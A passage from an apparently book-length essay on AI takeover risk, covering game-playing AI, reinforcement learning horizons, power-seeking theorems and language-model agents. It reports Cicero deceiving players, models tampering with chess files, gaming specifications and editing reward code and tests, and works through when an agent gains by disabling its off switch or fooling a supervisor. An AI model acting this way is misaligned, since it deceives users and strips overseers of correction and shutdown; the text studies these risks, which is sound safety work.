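where $Q(s,a)$ is the move's average value, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and 80 tries have produced an average value of 0.10. Move B had a probability of only 0.1, but its three tries averaged 0.30. A scores about 0.17 and B scores 0.55, so the search looks at B next.

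The program plays both sides of each training game in this way. When a game ends, the result $z$ is 1, 0 or −1, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term makes the network better at predicting results. In the second, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of visits that the search gave each move, so the network learns to suggest immediately the moves that the search found only after a lot of computation. The last term keeps the weights small. The next search starts from the network's better suggestions and finds better moves, which become the new training target.

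AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match between them, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the promising ones.

### Why the goal stays on the board

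AlphaZero compares possible futures and picks actions that lead to the outcome it was trained to reach, which is a very pure form of agency. But its network's input describes only the game, and every future it can compare is a sequence of legal moves. More computing power lets it find better sequences, but none of them copies the program to another machine or persuades an engineer to leave it running.

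The usual argument about self-preservation applies to game programs, but only within the game. A chess program protects its king because it cannot win after checkmate, and it captures pieces because captures help with almost any plan. It does not protect its power supply or resist being unplugged, even in a winning position, because its model of the world does not include power cuts.

A Go move can affect the world outside the game, for instance by making a human opponent lose heart. AlphaZero had no chance to learn to do this on purpose, because it trained only against itself. A program trained against people might learn which positions tire or confuse them, but it could exploit these weaknesses only by playing moves, and its aim would still be to win the game.

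A general training method can produce narrow programs. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, calls it surprising that one architecture could master Go, chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the copy that played chess could not play Go. Aguirre lists AlphaZero's successor MuZero as a general-purpose system, which seems a better description of the training method than of any one trained player.

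A single agent trained on many different games would be harder to classify. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that some agents could already plan and act in simplified simulated environments as effectively as people. If the games included shops, computer networks and people, skill at playing them would begin to count as general knowledge, and the fact that they were games would no longer be a reason to think the agent safe.

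### Cicero and moves made of words

Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control European powers and negotiate before submitting their moves. Players need allies to gain an advantage, but each is trying to win alone, so alliances tend to end in betrayal. Cicero planned its moves and used a language model to write messages based on them. In an online league, it scored more than twice the average of the human players.

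Meta wanted Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" and trained it on a selection of truthful messages. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game records and concluded that Meta had failed to make it honest. Playing France in one game, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. The agreement with Germany came first, so Cicero could not have made an honest promise to England and then changed its plan. On another occasion, after the system had been offline for ten minutes, Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

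*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well Cicero communicated. In two dozen games with Cicero, human players marked the messages they thought were lies. Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans, who could reliably tell which player was the AI. In another 180 games, copies of Cicero played each other with different kinds of messages. Playing France instead of Russia was worth about 2.8 extra supply centres (the territories that decide the game), while the most useful kind of message was worth about 0.2, too small to distinguish from chance. Cicero therefore seems to have won mainly by strategy.

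These findings are compatible. Park and colleagues show that Cicero sometimes deceived people, while Wongkamjan and colleagues show that it did so less than human players and gained little from talking. The remaining disagreement is partly about what "deception" means. Park and colleagues define it as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth, which does not require the system to have beliefs or intentions. By that definition, the poker program Pluribus also deceives when it bluffs. Someone who thinks deception requires an intention to mislead can accept all the game records and still deny that Cicero deceived anyone.

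A program's safety depends more on how it behaves than on whether it is called an agent. Cicero was trained to be honest, but deception evidently still gave it an advantage. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) attributes Cicero's deception to a game that penalises players for revealing hostile plans, and acknowledges that its own scheme for classifying deception research would not have flagged the project in advance.

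Unlike AlphaZero, Cicero also sent people messages, which could change what they believed about matters outside the game. It used these messages only to play Diplomacy, and its plans were still lists of moves, so it was very unlikely to take over anything. But its safety depended more on how narrowly it planned than on limits to what it could output.

### Superhuman skill without robustness

A program that beats every human can still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its weights.

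The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the researchers blocked this tactic, a second adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needed to beat the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

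Human amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack from its games and used it without computer help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of their games, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to fix the weakness in three ways:

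- KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original adversary. After further training against this version, the adversary won 92% of games.
- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move.
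- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, and it lost to ring attacks too.

They suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only itself rarely meets an opponent that can exploit its blind spots.

In Go, the worst result of this weakness is a lost game. People might be able to stop a more general rogue AI by exploiting similar blind spots, but this would probably be harder. Wang and colleagues had a frozen copy of KataGo to practise against for as long as they liked, and an AI trying to evade control would be unlikely to provide one.

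The results are more worrying for plans to have AI systems supervise each other. Bengio and colleagues propose using a trustworthy AI to block dangerous actions by other systems, and say it must be at least as capable as the system it supervises. But KataGo was far better at Go than the adversary and still lost. However capable a supervisor was, it would therefore need training and testing against systems that are trying to fool it.

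### When a language model is told to win

In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues reported that language models told to win at chess tampered with the game. An ordinary chess engine given the same aim has no way to do this. Stockfish, in the version that played AlphaZero, scored a position by adding up features such as material and king safety, each multiplied by a weight:

$$v(s,w) = \phi(s)^\top w.$$

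The program then searched for the move that led to the best score against the opponent's strongest replies. It represented winning only through this calculation, and it could output only legal moves. Even in a hopeless position, it simply played the move with the best score.

A language model starts from the instruction in words, and if it can also run commands, its options include much more than chess moves. Suppose the current position is stored in a file that the model can edit. Write $A$ for the set of plans that use only legal moves, $B$ for the set of plans that use other commands, and $P(a)$ for the chance that plan $a$ ends with the computer recording a win. Then

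$$\max_{a \in A \cup B} P(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} P(a).$$

Extra options never make the best available plan worse, and here they could make it much better. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a test of more than 50 language models, OpenAI's o3 on its low setting was rated only 758 on the Elo scale, which measures chess strength. A player rated 2,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games, while changing the file might work the first time.

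The obvious reply is that the model may have misunderstood the task. "Win" could mean "win by any means", and a person who wanted a fair game could have said so. More careful instructions do help, but not completely, as Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner found in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). They describe the chess experiment as a single toy setting and tested models in eight others. Specification gaming, in their sense, means taking an action that scores well but that the developers or users did not intend. (Researchers also call it reward hacking.)

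In one setting, a model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The instructions mentioned that an automatic check would look only for a correctly formatted answer to every task. The researchers counted a model as gaming the specification if it made up an acceptable answer without saying that the description was missing. All the leading models they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Explicitly telling the models not to exploit particular features of a task reduced this behavior substantially but did not eliminate it.

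Making up a summary or changing a chess position is far from taking over the world, but these experiments show that the argument about AlphaZero fails for a language model playing the same game. AlphaZero can pursue its goal only by making moves on the board. A language model with a code shell has other ways to get the result it was asked for, and it has learned enough about computers in training to find them.

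### Whether useful AI can remain a tool

If agency is part of the danger, developers could build only tools, which answer questions and leave the actions to people. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this would not last, for two reasons. The first is that a system that can act is economically more valuable than one that has to wait for a person to carry out its advice. In fast online chess, a player who has to read and approve each of an engine's suggestions would lose on time to an engine that moves by itself. Waiting for a person is also a disadvantage in share trading and in defence against cyberattacks.

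The other reason is that choosing actions also makes a system better at thinking. An agent can decide which data to learn from, which calculations are worth the time and when to look something up, and it can learn to make these decisions well. KataGo offers some support for this. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search it plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. With search, which lets it choose which continuations to examine, it plays far better than any human.

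Bengio and colleagues accept that competition between companies and between countries favours more agentic systems, but they think useful alternatives are possible and propose one called Scientist AI. One part of it would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. It would keep no goals from one question to the next, and training would reward it for accurate probabilities, regardless of what people did with them. Scientists could use such a system to compare hypotheses and choose experiments without giving it control of a laboratory.

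This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence requires a goal in the world. A program can search for the best explanation of some data as extensively as a chess program searches for the best move, without aiming to change anything outside the computer. Gwern is right that a system benefits from choosing its own calculations, but it could do that with accurate answers as its only goal. If it also needed to choose experiments, buy data or use other people's computers, the difference between seeking accurate answers and pursuing a goal in the world would be harder to maintain.

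The economic argument is harder to answer, though it applies more to some products than to others. The mammography software in the Swedish trial was very useful without taking any action. A company selling an automated office assistant has much more to gain from letting it act. Scientist AI also has no working large-scale version to compete with such products. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the relevant methods only on specialised problems with fairly short theories.

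Even a successful version of Scientist AI could become part of an agent. A user could ask it which action would most likely achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A simple program could run this loop without changing the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of Scientist AI could check questions and answers for danger, but they say technical measures would not be enough without laws and international agreements. Someone who had the weights and wanted an agent could leave the second copy out.

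## Reinforcement learning and long-horizon goals

AlphaZero learned to play board games by reinforcement learning (RL), so the method isn't dangerous in every case. People worry about it because RL with a different reward and a richer environment might produce a system that pursues a goal in the real world for months or years. Whether an RL system could do that depends partly on how far ahead it is trained to look.

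### Discounting and horizons

RL adjusts a system to increase its return, the discounted sum of its future rewards. Developers choose the discount factor $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for less than 0.01% as much.

If a system earned a reward of 1 at every step, its return would be

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

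This number is a rough measure of the horizon in steps. It isn't a cutoff, because when $\gamma$ is close to 1 about 37% of the total weight still lies beyond it. The horizon in real time also depends on how long a step lasts:

| $\gamma$ | Horizon in steps | If the system acts 10,000 times a second | If it acts once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 day |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 days |
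| 0.99 | 100 | 10 milliseconds | 100 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.1 seconds | 2.7 years |

Developers can also limit the horizon by dividing training into episodes, such as single games of Go. Rewards after the end of an episode don't count towards its return, so the horizon can't be longer than the episode even if $\gamma$ is 1.

### From recommendations to open environments

A system that makes one choice and gets its whole reward immediately has the shortest horizon. Suppose a news site uses RL to pick one of 20 articles for each visitor, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Here $\gamma$ is 0. Showing a reader an angry article today might make them more likely to click on angry articles next month, but training doesn't reward the system for those later clicks when it picks today's article.

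Even a recommender optimized only for the next click may change the reader's tastes as a side effect. A company can also select for long-run influence on readers without changing the discount factor $\gamma$, by testing several versions of the recommender and keeping whichever brings readers back most often over six months. This could contribute to cumulative social harm, but it is far from takeover because the system still only picks articles.

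Controlling a physical plant usually involves more steps but a limited environment. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported using RL to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor in Lausanne. The network learned in a simulator and then adjusted 19 magnetic coils on the real machine 10,000 times a second. An error in the simulator could have taught it something false about plasma, and a bad controller might damage an expensive machine. But the network took in plasma measurements and put out voltages, the plasma lasted a few seconds at most, and nothing in the training dealt with the people who ran the reactor.

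An open environment is one where the system can affect many things its designers did not list in advance. For example, an AI agent might have a web browser, a bank account and a code shell, and receive a reward equal to a company's profit over the next year. Training would reinforce anything that raised profit, including making a better product, misleading customers, hiding a loss from the auditors or talking a manager out of replacing the agent. The agent could find these strategies even if nobody had thought of them beforehand.

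### Why staying on helps with most goals

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and its operators plan to switch it off after 100 steps. It could instead spend its first 50 steps disabling the switch, earning nothing, and then earn 1 per step forever. Complying gives a return of $(1-\gamma^{100})/(1-\gamma)$ and disabling the switch gives $\gamma^{50}/(1-\gamma)$. Disabling the switch is therefore better when

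$$\gamma^{50} + \gamma^{100} > 1.$$

With the reward and the switch held fixed, the left side is about 0.005 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so complying is much better. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 0.97, and complying is still slightly better. At $\gamma = 0.999$ it is 1.86, and an agent that maximised its return would disable the switch.

This example assumes a reward that favours staying on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where we don't know the reward. It uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a list of states, a list of actions and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy gets the highest possible return.

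They define the power of a state as the ability to achieve a range of goals from it:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

$V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the best return the agent can get from state $s$ if the reward function is $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in $s$, averages over many reward functions, and rescales the result to the size of a single reward. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, since the agent can pick the better of the two.

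Having more options also makes an action more likely to be optimal. Suppose that shutdown leads to one final outcome and staying on lets the agent choose among three others. Each outcome lasts forever, and the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward will go for whichever outcome has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, so

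$$P(\text{staying on is optimal}) = \frac{3}{4}.$$

With $n$ outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the probability is $n/(n+1)$. With 99 of them it is 99%.

The result doesn't really depend on the rewards being random. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and only 6 of those give shutdown the highest number. Turner and colleagues use this kind of symmetry to prove their theorems. For any reward function that makes shutdown optimal, swapping some of its rewards produces a function that makes staying on optimal. "Most reward functions" in their paper means most of these rearrangements.

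The horizon matters here too. Suppose staying on leads first to a waiting state with its own reward $w$, and the choice among three outcomes comes one step later. If all the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and $r_0$ is the reward for being off, staying on is better when

$$r_0 < (1-\gamma)\,w + \gamma \max(r_1, r_2, r_3).$$

The right side averages $(1-\gamma)/2 + 3\gamma/4$, so the probability that staying on is optimal is $1/2 + \gamma/4$. For an agent that cares only about the next step, this is 1/2, which means it has no tendency either way. The probability rises steadily towards 3/4 as the agent becomes more patient.

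Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as a larger example. If the rules stay the same but the reward function varies, dying early is rarely the best policy, because a dead player can reach only one final screen while a living player can reach thousands of situations. They conclude that real agents that maximise average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible."

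"Power" also covers some harmless behaviour. The same theorems suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at others' expense, but the paper doesn't prove this, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

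### Agents that interfere with their own reward

Turner's argument does not specify the reward function. A different argument starts from how people deliver reward to an agent. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards it observes.

Suppose a device displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. After a while, the agent might have two theories: reward depends on the state of the world, or it depends on the number the camera sees. Both fit every observation so far. The agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with "1" written on it in front of the camera. It would then get a reward of 1, because the second theory is correct and the reward is whatever number the camera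 reads.

The argument that this ends in catastrophe uses six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as people at coming up with hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment.
2. It acts rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the theory that reward comes from the physical signal.
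4. Testing that theory is cheap.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will probably test whether it can control its reward. The last two imply that it can probably gain control and keep it from people who object. Once its reward is at the maximum, its only remaining task is to prevent interruptions. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen explained that the chance of an interruption never falls to zero, so the agent can always reduce it further by using more energy. The agent need not be hostile to people to cause the outcome described in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, in which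 it outcompetes them for energy until they have none left to grow food.

The assumptions are much more plausible for some systems than for others. The third assumption probably fails for AlphaZero. "The world is a Go board and winning earns reward" is a simple theory that fits everything AlphaZero has encountered. "The world contains a computer in a data centre, and reward comes from a number in its memory" needs much more detail to make the same predictions. An agent that manages a business already has to model computers and people, so the second theory would add little to its model of the world.

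The fourth depends on the horizon. Suppose the agent normally receives a reward of 0.5 per step and assigns a 1% probability to some trick with the camera raising this to 1. Trying the trick takes ten steps, which means giving up a reward of 5. If the agent maximizes reward over the next 100 steps, the expected gain is about $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 0.5$, which is less than it would give up. With a horizon of 10,000 steps, the expected gain is about 50, so the trick is worth trying.

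Cohen has designed an agent to which the argument does not apply, because its horizon is short. His Boxed Myopic AI works in a sealed room with one person. It tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode, which ends when the person presses the button that opens the door. Even if the agent understands how its advice would change the world outside, nothing that happens after the door opens can affect that reward, so it has no reason to try to influence what happens then.

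This is a good example of RL that could be very capable without much risk of takeover, provided the room really is sealed. But Cohen admits that it couldn't deal with the economy at high frequency, because everything has to go through the person in the room. In the abstract of a talk, Cohen says that short horizons, imitation of humans, and pessimism (judging each action by the worst outcome the agent considers plausible) all appear to reduce what a system can do. If that is right, a company that uses them will be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.

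### Whether real systems resemble these agents

The obvious objection to both arguments is that they are about idealised agents, which nobody has built. A neural network is never an optimal policy for anything complicated. KataGo is superhuman at Go, but an amateur can learn a trick that beats it. Developers also choose rewards deliberately instead of drawing them at random, and they could reward a system for shutting down when asked.

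Turner and colleagues accept that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite worlds, although they expect the main conclusions to generalise. Turner's later work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a theorem about policies that are only nearly optimal. If a policy always gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, it lowers a state's power by at most $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/\gamma$. In the example above, the gap in power between the two states was 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum return is 100, and the gap survives as long as the policy loses less than

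$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{0.99}{0.01} = 16.5.$$

So an agent can be noticeably worse than optimal and still achieve more from the state with more options. This partly answers the objection about optimality, but it doesn't show how many trained networks are that close to optimal in the real world. I suspect very few are on any hard task.

 

The objection that designers don't choose reward functions at random is harder to answer. If most reward functions favour staying on, designers are unlikely to avoid the problem by accident, but they might still avoid it deliberately. Turner and colleagues accept this, but add that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to write. The theorems are best read as a reason to expect the incentive by default, and they don't estimate how often a trained system will act on it.

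A third objection is that a network trained with RL need not care about reward at all, since reward is just what the training program uses to adjust the weights. Turner himself argued this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). Someone may know that heroin would feel wonderful and refuse it because they don't want to become a person who cares about nothing else. Likewise, an RL agent could know that it could seize its reward signal and not want to.

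Defenders of the reward argument reply that some tasks can't be done well that way. Suppose an agent has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 tries at each, and can learn what counts as success only from the reward. To do well, it has to form theories about where reward comes from and act on them. An agent that has learned this habit might apply it elsewhere. The reply seems right about such tasks, but it leaves open how much of an agent's behaviour the habit would govern.

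The two sides disagree less about shutdown than about motives. An agent that cares about something other than reward still has a reason to control its reward signal, because further training could change what it cares about. Whether or not it cares about reward, people who can shut it down are an obstacle to its goals. The objection does mean that no one can confidently infer an agent's goal from its reward function. This weakens predictions of good goals as well as bad ones, since even a well-chosen reward doesn't guarantee a good goal.

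### Wrong goals and hacked rewards in experiments

Experiments have shown that RL systems can learn a goal their designers didn't intend even when the reward is correct. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The system behaves as intended in training and testing, and the unintended goal shows only when conditions change.

In the standard demonstration, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. The reward had always been for getting the coin, but going right had earned exactly the same reward in training. Putting the coin in random places in some of the training levels made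 the mistake less common.

The agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong thing, whereas one that had simply become incompetent would have fallen into a pit. This is why the experiment worries people who think about much more capable systems. But the agent's aim was only to reach a place on a screen, so the experiment is evidence about how training can go wrong, not about power-seeking.

Reward hacking is different because the reward itself is flawed. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets as they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

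More capable systems find loopholes in their reward more reliably. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, and the one with the highest reward exploits a mistake in how the reward was specified. A system that compares ten plans at random has a 1% chance of finding that plan, while a system that compares all of them will always choose it. The same reward can therefore work well with a weak system and fail with a stronger one.

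Besides exploiting its reward, an agent can change how the reward is calculated. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the reward function is usually just computer code, which an agent may have an incentive to rewrite. The paper compares this to a 1954 experiment in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The boat could only steer and accelerate, so it had no way to tamper with its reward, but a language model with a code shell can at least try.

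In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game. It could game an early task by flattering the user's political views, and a later one by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then put the model in a setting where it could edit the code that calculated its reward, something it had never practised. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A comparison model that had not gone through the series never edited the code in 100,000 trials.

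The rate of tampering was about 0.14%, and the researchers had designed the tasks to encourage gaming. Still, the model went from minor cheating to a more serious kind that it had not been trained on. Training it not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it, and adding ordinary harmlessness training did not prevent it either.

Tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues showed that the milder behaviour is now common in leading models. But the tasks were short, and a model that makes up an answer to satisfy an automatic check is not trying to secure its reward far into the future. The experiments support the claim that RL can reward the wrong thing and that the effects can spread, but they are much weaker evidence that RL produces agents with long-term plans.

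### A proposal to bar long-term planning agents

If the danger comes from combining long horizons with great capability, a law could target that combination and leave the rest of RL alone. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024), published in *Science*, proposed this. Kolt is a legal scholar, and the other authors include Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

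Cohen and colleagues propose that nobody be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them, and that reporting be mandatory. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. RL agents with long horizons are the main example, but an agent could meet the definition without RL.

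The argument for a ban rather than a safety test is that the test can't work. To find out whether an agent would escape human control if it could, testers would have to give it a real chance to escape, and it might succeed. They could fake the chance instead, but an agent that recognised the fake would have a strong incentive to behave well until its release. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen said that such tricks might work for years and produce hundreds of papers, then fail on the first system that recognised them.

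This argument is strong for an agent that is already capable of taking over, but weaker for the less capable agents that come before it. Tests on those earlier agents can still catch bad behaviour, as the experiment on reward tampering did, and a developer could stop there. But passing such tests doesn't show that the next, more capable agent is safe.

Cohen thinks some possible long-term planning agents would be "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build one or check that it is safe. He would relax the rules if researchers learned how. He accepts that a ban on such agents would catch some systems that would have been harmless.

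The proposal would permit many AI systems. A tumour classifier doesn't plan, and neither a one-step recommender nor the fusion controller has a long horizon. AlphaZero plans to the end of a game, so it is debatable whether it meets the definition, but it can't thwart human control and would therefore fall below the capability threshold. Other long-term planners that aren't very capable would also be legal.

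Cohen considers systems that only imitate people much safer than RL agents, because getting better at imitating a human doesn't make a system better than a human at achieving its goals. For the same reason, he likes the idea of imitation systems supervising one another, which would amount to an organisation of humans. He doesn't trust RL agents to supervise one another, because one that gained control of the rewards could set all its supervisors' rewards to the maximum, and people would have nothing better to offer them.

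Today's language models don't fit neatly into either category. Cohen called them RL systems in a technical sense, though not very strong ones, because most of their ability came from imitating human text. Developers have relied more on RL since then, so applying a rule based on this distinction would require checking how each model was trained. A developer could also retrain a legal imitation system to pursue a long-term goal, perhaps at far less cost than building an agent from scratch.

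The capability threshold is the other difficulty. Cohen suggests that the law should use proxies for capability, and the usual proxy is training compute. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, considers compute insufficient and proposes looking at the sequences of actions an agent carries out on its own. This measure is closer to what people are worried about, but it describes what an agent does after someone has built it, and the *Science* proposal is meant to allow intervention before then.

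### What makes an RL system more worrying

Bengio and colleagues suggest making an agent safer by narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions, or letting it plan only over a short horizon. Capability also matters, since an agent with a long horizon but little skill would mostly fail.

| System | Horizon | What it models | What it can act on | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News recommender | One choice | Readers' clicks | Articles on a page | Modest |
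| Fusion controller | Seconds at most | Plasma and magnets | 19 coils | High at one task |
| AlphaZero | One game | Positions on a board | Legal moves | Superhuman at one task |
| Boxed Myopic AI (a design) | One episode | Possibly the whole world | One room | Possibly very high |
| Business agent (hypothetical) | A year or more | People, companies, computers | Internet and money | Depends on the model |

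Only the last of these could score high in every column. In the others, a low score in one column can make up for high scores elsewhere, though some low scores are more dependable than others. AlphaZero's narrow model of the world is a very dependable limit, because a network that has seen only board positions has no way to learn about power supplies. The sealed room is less dependable, because it fails if the agent finds a way out that the designers overlooked.

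Developers can easily set the time horizon of the training reward through the discount factor $\gamma$, but the goals the system learns may not have the same horizon. An agent trained in short episodes could still learn a longer-term goal, much as the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. This is more likely if the system began as a language model, because it was trained on a great deal of text about people with long-term plans.

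Low capability is the least dependable reason for safety, because developers are trying to increase capability. An agent that is harmless only because it performs poorly will stop being harmless when it improves. Among RL-trained robots, one that learned to walk in a simulator resembles the fusion controller, while one that takes open-ended instructions in people's homes is closer to the business agent.

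## Large language models: breadth, agency and access together

An AI that could take over would need broad knowledge, a goal it pursues over time, and ways to act on the world. Large language models (LLMs) come closer to combining these than any other kind of AI in wide use.

The scheme that sorts AI systems by general knowledge and agency comes from a 2023 post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thought GPT-4 posed little danger of takeover. It knew more than most people about most topics, but it mostly lacked agency, goals and direct ways to interact with the world. Millidge took this as evidence that knowledge and agency are largely independent, which still seems right. If so, developers can also add agency to a model that already has the knowledge, and they have been doing so since.

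### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Breadth comes from pre-training. Internet text includes server manuals, reports of break-ins, sales advice and novels about people who deceive each other, so the model learns something about each of the skills an escape would require.

Agency comes partly from later training. Developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, such as fixing a fault in a large program, and give a reward if the program passes its tests at the end. Suppose each attempted fix has a 30% chance of working. A model that gives up after one failure earns the reward 30% of the time. A model that tries up to five different fixes earns it

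$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

of the time, so training reinforces persistence. The trouble is that this reward treats all obstacles alike. Some are bugs, and others are there because somebody wanted to keep the model out of something. Unless the developers penalise it, getting round a missing permission earns as much as getting round a bug.

The rest of the agency comes from ordinary software known as a scaffold, which connects the model to tools and runs it in a loop:

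1. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of the tools it can use.
2. The model writes some text, which may include a command.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the model's input.
4. The model reads the longer input and writes its next command, until it reports that it has finished or runs out of time.

If $h_t$ is everything in the input at step $t$, $a_t$ is the text the model writes and $o_t$ is the result of running it, then

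$$a_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t,\, a_t,\, o_t).$$

The weights $\theta$ stay the same throughout, and the model only turns text into more text. But its input contains the goal and a growing record of what has happened, so its command at step 200 can depend on a failure at step 3. This is enough for the model to follow a plan, detect that the plan isn't working and switch to another.

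A language model's access depends on the tools it is given. With a code shell, it can reach whatever the shell can reach, which might be an empty folder or a company's entire network. The same weights can therefore be a passive translator in one product and an agent with internet access in another, and turning the first into the second may take a few dozen lines of code.

### How long a task they can complete

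The best-known measure of these agents comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers time human experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, run AI agents on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

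where $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes an expert time $t$, and $k$ sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is $h$. If $h$ is 16 hours and $k$ is 1, the agent completes 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these horizons:

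| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

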